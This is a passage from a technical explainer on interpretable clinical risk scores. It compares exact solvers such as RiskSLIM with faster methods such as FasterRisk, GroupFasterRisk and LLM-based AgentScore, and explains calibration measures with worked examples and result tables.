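Even a linear program becomes slow with thousands of cuts, so LCPA adds them as lazy constraints. The solver uses only a relevant subset while splitting regions and checks the full set when it finds a whole-number answer. Leaving out a cut can only lower the envelope, so the bounds remain valid, though some may be weaker.

Discrete coordinate descent improves the best score found. It takes a whole-number score, changes the single coefficient that lowers the objective most, and repeats this until no single change helps. With the ten patients, it would go straight from five points to one. A lower best loss also helps the proof, because LCPA can then discard more regions. Coordinate descent can get stuck, however, when an improvement requires two changes at once, such as replacing one item with another in a score already at its size limit.

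Sequential rounding turns fractional answers, which LCPA otherwise uses only for splitting, into whole-number ones. It rounds one coefficient at a time, each time choosing the coefficient and direction that give the lowest objective. This avoids trying every possible rounding, of which there are about two million for 20 features and an intercept if every coefficient is a fraction. The method still evaluates the loss many times, so LCPA can first run it on a random sample of patients and check only promising results on the full data. In a test with 30 features, sequential rounding followed by coordinate descent improved on basic LCPA, but coordinate descent alone improved on it more.

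Bound tightening raises the lower bound with simple arithmetic. Suppose C0, the penalty for each item, is 0.02, the best objective so far is 0.59, and the loss cannot be below 0.50. The penalty of an optimal score is then at most 0.09, so the score has at most four items. If the solver has also proved that the objective is at least 0.585, the loss of an optimal score must be at least 0.585 − 4 × 0.02 = 0.505. Each tighter limit may tighten another, so the solver repeats these calculations until no limit changes. When C0 is tiny, as it is when the user sets a size limit, the penalty barely restricts the number of items, but the limits on the loss still apply.

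Ustun and Rudin also run ordinary CPA before LCPA. They allow decimals in this first run, where CPA does not stall, and keep its cuts for LCPA. They then round and polish the fractional answers to give LCPA a good score to start from.

A lookup table saves further time. With at most five yes-or-no items worth −5 to 5 points each and an intercept from −100 to 100, a patient's total can take only 251 values. The computer can calculate the loss once for each value, then look it up for each patient.

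### Gaps after 20 minutes

Ustun and Rudin ran the improved LCPA on six public datasets for at most 20 minutes each, on a single processor. They allowed five items with points from −5 to 5. The last column below is the loss multiplied by one minus the gap, which gives the lowest loss the solver had not ruled out.

| Dataset and outcome | Samples | Features | Gap | Loss found | Lowest loss not ruled out |
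|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mammo: breast cancer | 961 | 14 | 0.0% | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| mushroom: poisonous | 8,124 | 113 | 0.0% | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| telemarketing: opens an account | 41,188 | 57 | 3.5% | 0.289 | 0.279 |
| rearrest: arrested after release | 22,530 | 48 | 3.9% | 0.609 | 0.585 |
| income: earns over $50,000 | 32,561 | 36 | 9.7% | 0.385 | 0.348 |
| spambase: spam e-mail | 4,601 | 57 | 27.8% | 0.349 | 0.252 |

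They describe the remaining gaps as small, but that understates the last one. Even a gap of a few per cent can matter, because much of the loss is unavoidable. In the rearrest data, a model that gave everyone the average risk of 59% would have a loss of 0.677. The RiskSLIM score lowers this by 0.068, and the solver could not rule out a further reduction of 0.024, about a third of that improvement.

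RiskSLIM's income score was not optimal. For comparison, the team also fitted 1,100 logistic regressions, rounded each one, and polished the results with coordinate descent. This produced a five-item score with a loss of 0.383, slightly below RiskSLIM's 0.385. A longer run of LCPA might have found this score too.

Calculating cuts took less than 1% of the running time on every dataset, so the number of samples does not explain the differences in the table. Ustun and Rudin name three things that affect the difficulty, one of which is correlation between features. If a dataset records both a diagnosis of hypertension and a high blood pressure reading, swapping one for the other may barely change the loss. If every item in a five-item score has a substitute like this, the score has 32 versions with nearly equal loss, and the solver has to rule out all but one. Their artificial data were hard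 for this reason, because the extra features were noisy copies of nine original features from a breast cancer dataset.

Problems are also harder when features are continuous, as in the spam data, or when no score separates the outcomes well. When many scores do well, as with the mushroom data, the lower bound soon gets close to the best of them.

LCPA can find the best score and prove it is the best even when doctors add their own requirements. It did so within 20 minutes on a seizure-risk problem with 87 variables and 5,427 recordings. The doctors limited the score to four items, and their other requirements added 20 constraints.

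LCPA can run on any integer programming solver that lets outside code add cuts during the search, but Ustun's published code, *risk-slim*, requires CPLEX, IBM's commercial solver. The code's page lists no packaged releases and has a notice that development will resume in autumn 2020.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate proves that no permitted score has a lower objective on the training data. If the intensive care unit's four-item score, which had an AUC of 0.70, is certified and does about as well in cross-validation as in training, the unit's rules for the score are the likely cause of the poor result. The unit can then compare this score with a certified five-item score and decide whether the extra item is worth the time.

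However, the proof covers only the logistic loss, so another score may have a higher AUC. This happened with the mammogram data, even on the training set. RiskSLIM's certified score had an AUC of 0.849, while a score made by rescaling and rounding the coefficients of a logistic regression reached 0.852. But the rounded score's probabilities were so poor that its logistic loss was 0.745, worse than giving everyone a risk of 50%.

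A certificate also applies only to the data used to fit the score. If a hospital failed to record some of its patients' strokes, the optimal score fits the incomplete records. A different sample from the same hospital may have a different optimal score, and only external validation can show how a score performs elsewhere.

An optimal score is not necessarily fair. Many scores may have almost the same loss as the best one and still treat groups of people differently. These near-equal models are called the Rashomon set. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) uses SLIM to find an accurate score for reoffending, with a certificate of optimality or a known gap, and then searches its Rashomon set for less discriminatory scores. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) modifies SLIM's integer program to find the near-optimal score that most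 favours a protected group, with a cap on the number of items.

### Exact solvers in 2025 and 2026

LCPA enforces the limit on items only weakly when it allows decimals. In RiskSLIM, the condition −5α ≤ λ ≤ 5α links a feature's points, λ, to the switch α, which is 1 if the score uses the feature. In the linear program, α can be a fraction, so a feature worth half a point needs an α of only 0.1. A limit of five items then allows 50 features with half a point each. The lower bound can be far too low because it allows for models with many more features than the user's limit.

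*GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (Liu, Lodi and Shafiee, 2026) uses a tighter version called the perspective relaxation. The models include a penalty on the square of each coefficient, and the relaxation divides each square by α. With a coefficient of 0.5 and an α of 0.1, the square counts as 2.5 instead of 0.25. When α is 1, the division changes nothing, so real models keep the same objective. Fractional use of a feature incurs a larger penalty, which raises the lower bound.

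Their solver calculates these bounds mostly by multiplying matrices and vectors, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly. It can also obtain a valid bound before fully solving the relaxation, and it discards a region as soon as that bound exceeds the best loss found. An earlier version, which Liu, Shafiee and Lodi (2025) describe in *Scalable First-order Method for Certifying Optimal k-Sparse GLMs*, proved optimality for three of four large test problems within two minutes and for the fourth in about ten.

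The largest test in the 2026 paper is a logistic regression on drug discovery data with 2,300 samples and 89,989 features. The team compared their solver with two commercial ones, Gurobi and MOSEK. Gurobi approximated the logistic loss with cutting planes, much as RiskSLIM does. All three solvers started from the same solution and had a two-hour time limit.

| Maximum features in model | New solver | Gurobi | MOSEK |
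|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 s | 683 s | 1,075 s |
| 10 | 66 s | 2,304 s | Out of memory |
| 15 | 116 s | 3,005 s | Out of memory |
| 20 | 223 s | 0.07% gap left | Out of memory |
| 25 | 629 s | 0.12% gap left | Out of memory |

With a GPU, the 25-feature model took 84 seconds. Cutting planes did much worse on artificial logistic data with 1,000 to 16,000 features, where Gurobi still had gaps of 35% to 66% after two hours. The new solver closed all of these gaps in under five minutes. Size was again a poor guide to difficulty, as a ten-variable linear regression on bank data with only 4,735 features ran for the full two hours and ended with a gap of 0.01%.

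These are not risk scores, because the coefficients are decimals, and rounding them would invalidate the certificate. The solver branches only on whether the model uses each feature. *El0ps* (2025), another exact solver for sparse models, divides its regions in the same way. Once the features are chosen, the best decimal coefficients are easy to find. Finding the best whole-number points would still be an integer problem, so the solver would also have to branch on the points, as LCPA does.

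Other recent work keeps the whole-number points but changes the objective. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) optimises a more tractable measure related to the AUC. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) directly optimises the net benefit of treatment decisions, but requires a much larger integer program. That program needs a yes-or-no variable for each patient at each risk threshold, so 5,000 patients and ten thresholds require 50,000 of these variables. RiskSLIM's integer program has 117 variables for a dataset with 57 features, regardless of the number of patients.

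## Faster methods that give up the proof

A quick search within the intensive care unit's rules may find a better score than its four-item one, which has an AUC of 0.70. If it doesn't, the unit still cannot tell whether 0.70 is the limit. Liu and colleagues accepted this limitation when they designed FasterRisk in 2022. It builds a collection of risk scores in under five minutes without a commercial solver, but it cannot show how far any of them is from the best.

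FasterRisk first looks for a good model with decimal coefficients, then for close variants of that model, and only then converts each model's coefficients into the required whole-number points.

### Adding one item at a time

The search, known as a beam search, starts from an empty model. It estimates how much each candidate feature would lower the logistic loss and fits a one-item model for each of the ten most promising features. It then extends each of these models in the same way, which produces up to 100 two-item models, and keeps the best ten. It repeats this step until the models reach the user's size limit. Coefficients must stay between −5 and 5.

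A five-item model requires at most 410 full fits, with ten in the first round and 100 in each of the next four. The mushroom data have 113 features, which allow about 140 million sets of five features.

The search is faster because it assumes that one of the best five-item models contains one of the best four-item models. This assumption can fail when two findings predict well only as a pair, because neither may look promising enough alone to be kept in the first round. Keeping ten models instead of one makes the search less likely to miss such a pair. On the spam data, Liu and colleagues got better results by keeping more than ten.

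The lasso would also quickly produce a short model with decimal coefficients, but reducing the model to five coefficients shrinks those five so much that the fit worsens.

### Swapping items to collect variants

FasterRisk next removes one item from the best model and tries replacing it with each of the 50 features that seem most likely to lower the loss. It refits the model each time and keeps every variant whose loss is at most 30% above the original's. It does the same for each of the other items, so a five-item model can have up to 250 variants.

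The default tolerance of 30% is too loose to exclude any variants on a problem as hard as predicting rearrest. A loss 30% higher than that of RiskSLIM's rearrest score would be 0.79, well above the 0.677 that comes from giving every prisoner the average risk. Any fitted model does at least as well as that baseline on its training data. Users therefore need to check the variants' losses before treating them as equals.

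### Multiplying before rounding

For the ten patients who share a sign, RiskSLIM's best score was one point. The logistic function turns this into a risk of 73.1%, although seven of the ten had the event. FasterRisk can correct the mismatch with a multiplier, a positive number m by which it divides the total s before converting it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s/m))

With one point and a multiplier of about 1.18, the predicted risk is 70.0%. The score sheet still shows one point, and only the risk table changes, so the user doesn't have to divide by the multiplier.

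A multiplier also changes how much a point is worth. One point is the smallest weight RiskSLIM can give a yes-or-no finding, and it multiplies the odds of the event by about 2.7. With a multiplier of 2.5, a point multiplies the odds by about 1.5, close to the effect of a CHADS2 point.

To choose a multiplier, FasterRisk works out how far it can scale up the decimal coefficients before the largest reaches 5. It then tries 20 evenly spaced values between 1 and that maximum, rounds the scaled coefficients each time, and keeps the version with the lowest logistic loss. The six coefficients that lost half their findings when rounded directly show the benefit. Their largest multiplier is 5/1.45, or 3.45:

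| Decimal coefficient | Multiplied by 3.45 | Points | Points divided by 3.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | 5.00 | 5 | 1.45 |
| 0.87 | 3.00 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 0.83 | 2.86 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 0.47 | 1.62 | 2 | 0.58 |
| 0.23 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.15 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.29 |

All six findings now stay in the score, though the last one counts for nearly twice what it should. This table rounds each number to the nearest whole number. FasterRisk instead rounds one coefficient at a time, and at each step picks the coefficient and direction that keep patients' totals closest to what they were, so later steps can offset earlier ones. Here, four coefficients in a row are rounded up, so the method might well round 0.52 down to compensate.

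### How much harm rounding can do

Liu and colleagues prove a limit on the loss that this rounding adds:

L(w⁺) − L(w) ≤ √( n · Σi Σj (li · xij)² · uj · (1 − uj) )

L is the total loss over all n patients, w is the list of decimal coefficients, and w⁺ is the rounded list. xij is the value of feature j for patient i, and uj is the fractional part of coefficient j. li is the steepest slope that patient i's loss can have between the rounded-down and rounded-up coefficients.

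The term uj(1 − uj) is zero when a coefficient is already a whole number and largest, at 0.25, when it is halfway between two whole numbers. Findings that a patient doesn't have add nothing, because xij is zero. Patients whose outcomes the model already predicts correctly and with confidence add little, because their loss is nearly flat.

The bound can be very loose, although they call it tight. For the ten patients, rounding 0.847 to 1 raises the average loss by 0.002, whereas the formula allows an increase of up to 0.21. Larger multipliers lower the bound because the formula divides the feature values by the multiplier. With a multiplier of 5, the bound falls to about 0.04.

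The bound also compares the score only with the decimal model it came from, so it can't show whether the beam search missed a much better model. An exact solver for decimal models, like the one Liu, Lodi and Shafiee published in 2026, could in principle fix this by giving a lower bound on the loss of all decimal models with the same number of items. That bound would hold for the scores too, because dividing a score's points by its multiplier gives such a model.

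### The comparison with RiskSLIM

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on nine public datasets, with a limit of 900 seconds for RiskSLIM. It finished on the small mammogram dataset but ran out of time on larger ones:

| Dataset and outcome | Samples | Features | RiskSLIM timed out above |
|---|---|---|---|
| mushroom: poisonous | 8,124 | 113 | 7 items |
| adult: earns over $50,000 | 32,561 | 36 | 4 items |
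| bank: opens an account | 41,188 | 55 | 3 items |
| COMPAS: arrested within two years | 6,907 | 134 | 2 items |
| FICO: defaults on a loan | 10,459 | 1,917 | 1 item |

The last two datasets are hard partly because the team split each continuous variable into yes-or-no features, one for each value that occurs in the data. Neighbouring features are therefore nearly identical, which slows the proof.

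When RiskSLIM timed out, it had not proved its risk score optimal, so the comparison used the best score it had found. FasterRisk generally had the higher AUC on both training and test data. The results were much the same when RiskSLIM was given an hour. In a final test, RiskSLIM ran for four days on one training set per dataset, with a limit of ten items. FasterRisk still had the lower loss except on the mushroom and spam data, where the two were close.

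The team attributes the difference that remains after four days to the multipliers, since slow searching is no longer the obvious explanation. They estimate that a maximum multiplier of 3 makes the search space for five-item scores 243 times larger (3 to the fifth power). FasterRisk can beat even a certified RiskSLIM score because the certificate covers only scores with a multiplier of 1. When the team switched off parts of FasterRisk one at a time, they found that the multipliers helped especially on seven of the nine datasets. A fair test of the two searches would allow both methods the same multipliers.

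Results from another group are less one-sided. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) compares its own method with FasterRisk and RiskSLIM on eight hospital prediction tasks. FasterRisk had a mean AUC of 0.68 and RiskSLIM 0.66, but FasterRisk's higher average came from large leads on two tasks. RiskSLIM was ahead on four of the other six and level on two.

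### Limits on variables and on the shape of the points

Rules are also harder to impose without integer programming. FasterRisk lets users limit the number of items and set a separate range for each item's points, so they can rule out negative points for hypertension. It has no setting for a rule such as "include male only if the score also includes hypertension or a BMI of at least 30", which RiskSLIM can express as one inequality.

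FasterRisk's limit on the number of items is a poor guide to how much information a user must collect. The five-item score it found for the COMPAS data has three cut-offs for the number of prior offences and two for age, so it needs only two facts about a person, but a five-item medical score could require five different blood tests.

*Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) presents GroupFasterRisk, a method developed for intensive care that adds a limit on the number of source variables. The user groups all the cut-offs for each variable, then limits the number of groups as well as the total number of cut-offs. A hospital can therefore ask for a score with at most 15 measurements and about 50 cut-offs. According to Zhu and colleagues, this is far larger than RiskSLIM can handle.

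The method can also require the points for a variable to only rise or only fall as its value increases, a property called monotonicity. One of their 15-variable scores uses a patient's highest level of urea nitrogen in the blood, which rises when the kidneys fail. Patients get 0 points up to a level of 15, then 2, 5 and 7 points above 64. Without the constraint, a few unusual patients in the data might have made the points drop at the highest levels. The team left the lowest glucose level unconstrained, and its points rise on both sides of the range from 63 to 106. That pattern makes medical sense, but the method cannot yet enforce it because its constraints only cover points that always rise or always fall.

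Building a score took up to two hours on a laptop with data from 30,238 patients. (The section on whether deep networks predict better covers the accuracy of these scores.)

### Many scores, nearly equal

The Rashomon set of near-equal models takes its name from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Liu and colleagues print two members of such a set, which estimate the risk that a breast lesion is malignant:

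| Finding | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular shape | 4 | 4 |
| Sharply defined margin | −5 | −5 |
| Spiky margin | 2 | 2 |
| Age 60 or over | 3 | 3 |
| Oval shape | −2 | not used |
| Age 45 or over | not used | 1 |
| AUC on test data | 0.853 | 0.859 |

With only about 190 patients in the test data, the difference in AUC means little, so a clinical team could choose between the scores on other grounds. If radiologists often disagree about whether a lesion is oval, the team could use Score B, which doesn't include that item. Elsewhere, a team might reject a score because it needs a slow laboratory test or because one of its items looks medically absurd. Zhu and colleagues regard having this choice as a major advantage, since most algorithms return one model at a time and users must guess which setting would produce one they prefer.

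Two equally good scores can give the same patient different risks. For a woman of 50 with an oval lesion whose margin is neither sharply defined nor spiky, Score A gives −2 points and a risk of 22.8%, while Score B gives 1 point and a risk of 34.6%. In a clinic that acts on risks above 30%, her treatment would depend on which score the staff had picked. The AUC and the loss measure performance across all patients, so they do not show which figure is right for her.

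A pool also weakens any conclusion about which findings matter. Someone who saw only Score A might decide that an oval shape is an important sign, while someone who saw only Score B might decide that it is irrelevant. Oval lesions often have sharply defined margins, so the margin item probably carries much of the same information. When variables overlap in this way, a finding's inclusion in the score shows that it is useful alongside the other items, but its absence is very little evidence that it is unimportant.

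FasterRisk's pool is only a sample of the Rashomon set. If each of five items in a score has one equally good substitute, there are 32 possible versions. Single swaps find the five that differ from the original in one item but miss the 26 that differ in two or more. A small pool is therefore weak evidence that few alternatives exist. Teams also need to choose a score from the pool before they look at test results, because the best of 50 test results will be partly luck.

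### A score for heart-pump patients

Mahesh, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Factors and Prediction Models for Early and Long-Term Mortality*, used FasterRisk to predict death within 90 days of receiving a left ventricular assist device, a pump that takes over much of the pumping from a failing heart. Their registry data covered 20,914 patients who received the device between 2013 and 2023, of whom 2,221 (10.6%) died within 90 days.

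| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 50 to 54 | 1 |
| Age 55 to 66 | 2 |
| Age 67 or over | 3 |
| Earlier heart surgery | 1 |
| Other heart surgery during the same operation | 1 |
| On an external heart-lung machine (ECMO) before the operation | 2 |
| Support for the right side of the heart as well | 5 |

The intercept is −9 and the multiplier is 2.734, so the risk is 1 / (1 + e^(−(score − 9)/2.734)). A 68-year-old who has had heart surgery before and needs a valve repaired during the operation scores 5, for a risk of 18.8%. Support for the right side of the heart would raise the score to 10 and the risk to 59.0%. Each point multiplies the odds of death by about 1.4. With a multiplier of 1, being 50 instead of 49 would multiply the odds by 2.7.

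The AUC was 0.69 in training and 0.67 on the 20% of patients held out for testing. This is not obviously better than the existing HeartMate Risk Score. Mahesh and colleagues cite an AUC of about 0.70 for that score in outside tests on early deaths, but nobody has compared the two scores on the same patients. The team also screened the variables with significance tests before running FasterRisk, so the search could choose only among those that passed.

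The largest item in the score, temporary support for the right side of the heart, needs particular caution. The score is meant for counselling patients before surgery, but the paper's analysis classes this support as something that happens during the operation. If surgeons decide on it only when the heart struggles during the operation, the patient will have been given a much lower risk estimate beforehand. The data also span a change from one generation of pumps to the next, which the score does not account for. The team wants the score tested at other centres before anyone uses it routinely.

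### Language models that propose the items

All the methods so far choose from features that someone has prepared. If nobody has calculated the fall in a patient's lung function since last year, no solver can use it. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar designed AgentScore to fill this gap using large language models, mainly GPT-5 in their tests.

One model proposes rules of permitted types, including ratios, changes over time and short combinations with "and" or "or". It receives descriptions of the variables and summary statistics but no individual records. Ordinary software then tests each rule on the data and rejects those that predict too poorly alone or flag mostly the same patients as a rule already in the pool. A second model removes rules that make no clinical sense. A third assembles a short checklist and revises it based on its measured performance.

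Every rule in the checklist is worth one point. A checklist for the risk of death in cystic fibrosis, for example, has four:

- lung function at least 15% below the patient's best in five years
- lung function at or below 50% of the predicted value
- lung function at or below 30% of the predicted value
- at least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home

Two points mean high risk. A patient at or below 30% meets both the second and third rules, so that finding alone is enough.

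On the eight hospital tasks, AgentScore had a mean AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.68 for FasterRisk. Much of the advantage probably comes from AgentScore's richer rules, since FasterRisk was limited to fixed features. The checks against data were essential, since a language model that wrote checklists without them reached only 0.59. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also showed 18 clinicians four of the checklists alongside matching FasterRisk scores. Twelve preferred AgentScore overall, one preferred FasterRisk and five had no preference. The clinicians were told to assume that both predicted equally well, so their answers concern only the format. A checklist with one point per item is easier to add up than a score with weights such as 5 and −3, but its single threshold gives a yes-or-no answer where a risk score would give a probability.

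### Points from boosted trees

Another group of methods adapts gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small corrections. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) restricts each correction to a single cut-off, such as "age 60 or over". The algorithm finds the cut-off that best reduces the current errors, adds a small part of its effect to the model, and repeats this hundreds of times. It often picks the same cut-off more than once, so it can merge the corrections into a short table at the end.

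The points are decimals. In a score for hospital admission with heart failure, smoking adds 1.1 points and being aged 60 to 69 adds 0.9. Because the points aren't rounded to whole numbers, each one gives the change in log risk, but they are harder to add in one's head.

Georgantas and Richiardi compared their method with AutoScore, a popular program that ranks variables with one machine-learning model and derives points from a separate regression. On four yes-or-no outcomes, their scores had a slightly higher AUC than AutoScore's and used 17 rules on average, compared with 41. Plain logistic regression had a higher AUC than their method on three of the four outcomes. They did not test RiskSLIM or FasterRisk, so their results do not show whether boosting finds better short scores than a direct search.

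*SHAPoint* (Meirman, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, starts with a black box, a boosted-tree model that can combine variables freely. It then calculates SHAP values, a common post-hoc explanation that divides each prediction among the variables. For each of the most influential variables, a small decision tree groups patients with similar SHAP values, and each group receives whole-number points. The finished table is interpretable by design because it contains the whole calculation, even though its points come from an explanation of another model.

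Meirman and colleagues compared SHAPoint with FasterRisk on three datasets at three sizes. When only the better version of each method is counted, SHAPoint had the higher AUC in four of the nine cases and FasterRisk in five. This is more mixed than the paper's description of SHAPoint as consistently better than FasterRisk or comparable to it. The difference in speed is clearer. On 70,000 records of heart disease patients and healthy people, the largest SHAPoint score took 5 seconds to build and reached an AUC of 0.792, while FasterRisk took 265 seconds and reached 0.778.

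### Predicting a measurement

Some diagnoses depend on whether a measurement crosses a threshold. Doctors diagnose pulmonary hypertension when the average pressure in the lung artery is too high, and measuring it requires a catheter in the heart. A score that estimates the pressure gives doctors more information than one that only predicts whether it is above the threshold. Grzeszczyk, Szczepański and colleagues (2025), in *RegScore*, adapted FasterRisk's beam search to this task by replacing the logistic loss with the squared error and allowing the score's points to be decimals.

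With five items, RegScore's estimates were off by 8.5 mmHg on average, a large error given the study's diagnostic threshold of 25 mmHg. When used only to decide who had the condition, the score was right for 86.6% of the test cases, compared with 85.4% for FasterRisk and 85.2% for RiskSLIM. Most people in the data had the condition, so all three figures are only a few percentage points above the 82% that a model would get by diagnosing everyone with it.

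Grzeszczyk and colleagues also built the scores with OKRidge, which uses branch and bound and can certify an optimum. Its five-item scores had an average error of 8.7 mmHg on the test patients, so they were no more accurate than those from the beam search.

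## Calibration: whether the stated risk matches what happens

A risk score is well calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts. Of 200 patients with a predicted risk of 50%, about 100 should have the event. Ustun and Rudin treat calibration as the main performance goal for a risk score, because doctors use the percentage itself to choose a cut-off or advise a patient.

They summarise calibration in one number, CAL:

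CAL = Σ (ns / n) · |ps − os|

The sum runs over all the scores that occur. Here n is the total number of patients, ns is the number with score s, ps is their predicted risk, and os is the share of them who had the event. An invented example with 1,000 patients shows the calculation:

| Total, including intercept | Patients | Events | Predicted risk | Observed risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
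| −2 | 400 | 60 | 11.9% | 15.0% | 3.1 points |
| −1 | 300 | 75 | 26.9% | 25.0% | 1.9 points |
| 0 | 200 | 90 | 50.0% | 45.0% | 5.0 points |
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 73.1% | 80.0% | 6.9 points |

CAL is the average gap, weighted by the number of patients in each row. In this example it is 3.5%. A reliability diagram plots the same information, with predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed risk on the vertical. Perfectly calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal. The points for −2 and 1 lie above it because the score underestimates those risks, and the other two lie below.

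CAL can make a well-calibrated model look poorly calibrated when there are few patients. If 24 patients each have a true risk of 50%, their observed rate will differ from 50% by about eight percentage points on average, by chance alone. Even a perfectly calibrated score would therefore have a CAL above zero, so CAL values from small and large datasets are not comparable.

### Good ranking with bad risks, and the reverse

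Suppose three equally large groups have true risks of 5%, 10% and 20%, and a model predicts 10%, 20% and 40%. The model ranks the patients correctly, so it has the same AUC as a model that predicts the true risks. But its CAL is 11.7%, and a clinic that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 15% would treat two of the groups instead of one.

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a test of two British models for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease on two million patients. The AUC was 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated the risks. With the usual cut-off of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. NICE Framingham would therefore lead to much more unnecessary treatment, despite its slightly better AUC.

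The opposite failure, good calibration with no ability to rank people by risk, occurred in Ustun and Rudin's telemarketing data, where 11.3% of people opened a bank account after a sales call. When the team rounded the coefficients of a logistic regression, every item dropped out and left only an intercept of −2, which gives everyone a risk of 11.9%. (The paper prints the intercept as 2, which would give 88.1%.) The model's CAL on the training data is 0.6%, the lowest of all the methods they tried, but its AUC is 0.5 because everyone gets the same risk. For this reason, the team used AUC rather than CAL to choose settings for their models.

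### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before:

| Level | Requirement | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the overall event rate | Compare the two numbers |
| Weak | Predicted risks are also neither too extreme nor too close to the average | Calibration intercept of 0 and slope of 1 |
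| Moderate | Of the patients with a predicted risk of 10%, 10% have the event, and so on for every other risk | Reliability diagram or smoothed curve |
| Strong | The predicted risk is right for every combination of findings | None that is practical |

The calibration slope is the coefficient from a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the log odds of the predicted risk. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, which is typical of overfitting, where a model has learned chance patterns in its training data. With a slope of 0.5 and no other error, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to a true risk of 75%, and a predicted 10% to 25%. The calibration intercept is the amount to add to everyone's log odds to make the average prediction correct. It is negative when the model overestimates risk.

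A model can have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 and still be wrong in the middle of its range, so weak calibration does not guarantee moderate calibration, which CAL measures. A precise calibration curve may need at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without it, and Van Calster and colleagues suggest reporting only the intercept and slope for smaller datasets. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, a 2024 guidance paper, strongly recommends a calibration plot for external validation, preferably with a smoothed curve rather than grouped points.

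In practice, a point score cannot achieve strong calibration. A CHADS2 score of 2 can come from a previous stroke alone or from hypertension and diabetes. Moderate calibration requires only that the predicted risk be right on average for everyone with two points, while strong calibration would require both groups to have the same risk of stroke. Five yes-or-no items allow 32 combinations, and a score usually has far fewer totals, so different combinations must share a predicted risk. Strong calibration "occurs only in utopia", according to the title of an abstract by Van Calster and others in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*.

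### The few risks that RiskSLIM can predict

RiskSLIM puts the total directly into the logistic function. If all the items are yes-or-no findings, the total is a whole number, and the score can give only these risks:

| Total | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

No patient can have a predicted risk between 11.9% and 26.9%, so a group with a true risk of 19% will get a prediction at least seven percentage points off. For the same reason, cut-offs of 15% and 25% select the same patients.

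This restriction matters most for uncommon events. The CHADS2 table lists seven stroke risks from 1.9% to 18.2%, but RiskSLIM could offer only 4.7% and 11.9% within that range. The optimiser can partly compensate by choosing items that sort patients into groups whose stroke rates are close to the available risks. FasterRisk's multipliers place the possible risks closer together.

### RiskSLIM against six ways of rounding

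Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM with six other methods on their six public datasets, using five-fold cross-validation and again a limit of five items. The other methods all start from the team's 1,100 logistic regressions, which differ in how they penalise large coefficients.

Three traditional methods start with the regression that has the best cross-validated AUC among those with at most five items. The first rounds its coefficients. The second, rescaled rounding, multiplies the coefficients before rounding so that the largest becomes 5 or −5. The third, unit weighting, gives every item one point or minus one point, much as the TIMI team did.

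The three pooled methods were new. They convert all 1,100 regressions into scores and only then pick the best one. The simplest just rounds the coefficients, another polishes the rounded scores with coordinate descent, and the last uses sequential rounding before the polishing. This table gives the average CAL and AUC on the test data for three of the datasets:

| Method | Income | Mammogram | Rearrest |
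|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 10.5%, 0.787 | 10.5%, 0.832 | 7.3%, 0.555 |
| Rescaled rounding | 19.5%, 0.813 | 16.2%, 0.846 | 24.2%, 0.692 |
| Unit weighting | 25.4%, 0.814 | 8.5%, 0.842 | 21.8%, 0.698 |
| Pooled rounding | 3.0%, 0.845 | 10.9%, 0.845 | 5.2%, 0.676 |
| Pooled rounding, polished | 3.1%, 0.854 | 7.1%, 0.841 | 1.4%, 0.676 |
| Pooled sequential rounding, polished | 4.2%, 0.832 | 7.4%, 0.845 | 3.8%, 0.677 |
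| RiskSLIM | 2.6%, 0.854 | 5.0%, 0.843 | 2.4%, 0.699 |

RiskSLIM had the best or joint best CAL on five of the six datasets, and the same was true of its AUC. Rescaled rounding had a higher AUC on the mammogram data, but only by a negligible 0.003. On the rearrest data, polished pooled rounding had a CAL of 1.4% against RiskSLIM's 2.4%, so its predicted risks were closer to the observed rates on average. But its AUC was clearly lower, meaning it was worse at distinguishing people who would be arrested from those who would not. RiskSLIM had the lower logistic loss, which reflects both properties, at 0.609 against 0.618.

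On the spam data, RiskSLIM had the lowest CAL of the seven, at 11.7%, but its predicted risks still differed from the observed rates by almost 12 percentage points on average.

Much of the improvement over traditional methods does not require an exact solver. On the income data, rounding a pool of 1,100 regressions instead of one reduced CAL from 10.5% to 3.0%, and RiskSLIM, which uses an exact solver, lowered it only slightly more, to 2.6%. The exact solver made more difference on the mushroom data, where RiskSLIM had a CAL of 1.8% and the best pooled method had 4.6%.

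### Why rescaling spoils the risks more than the ranking

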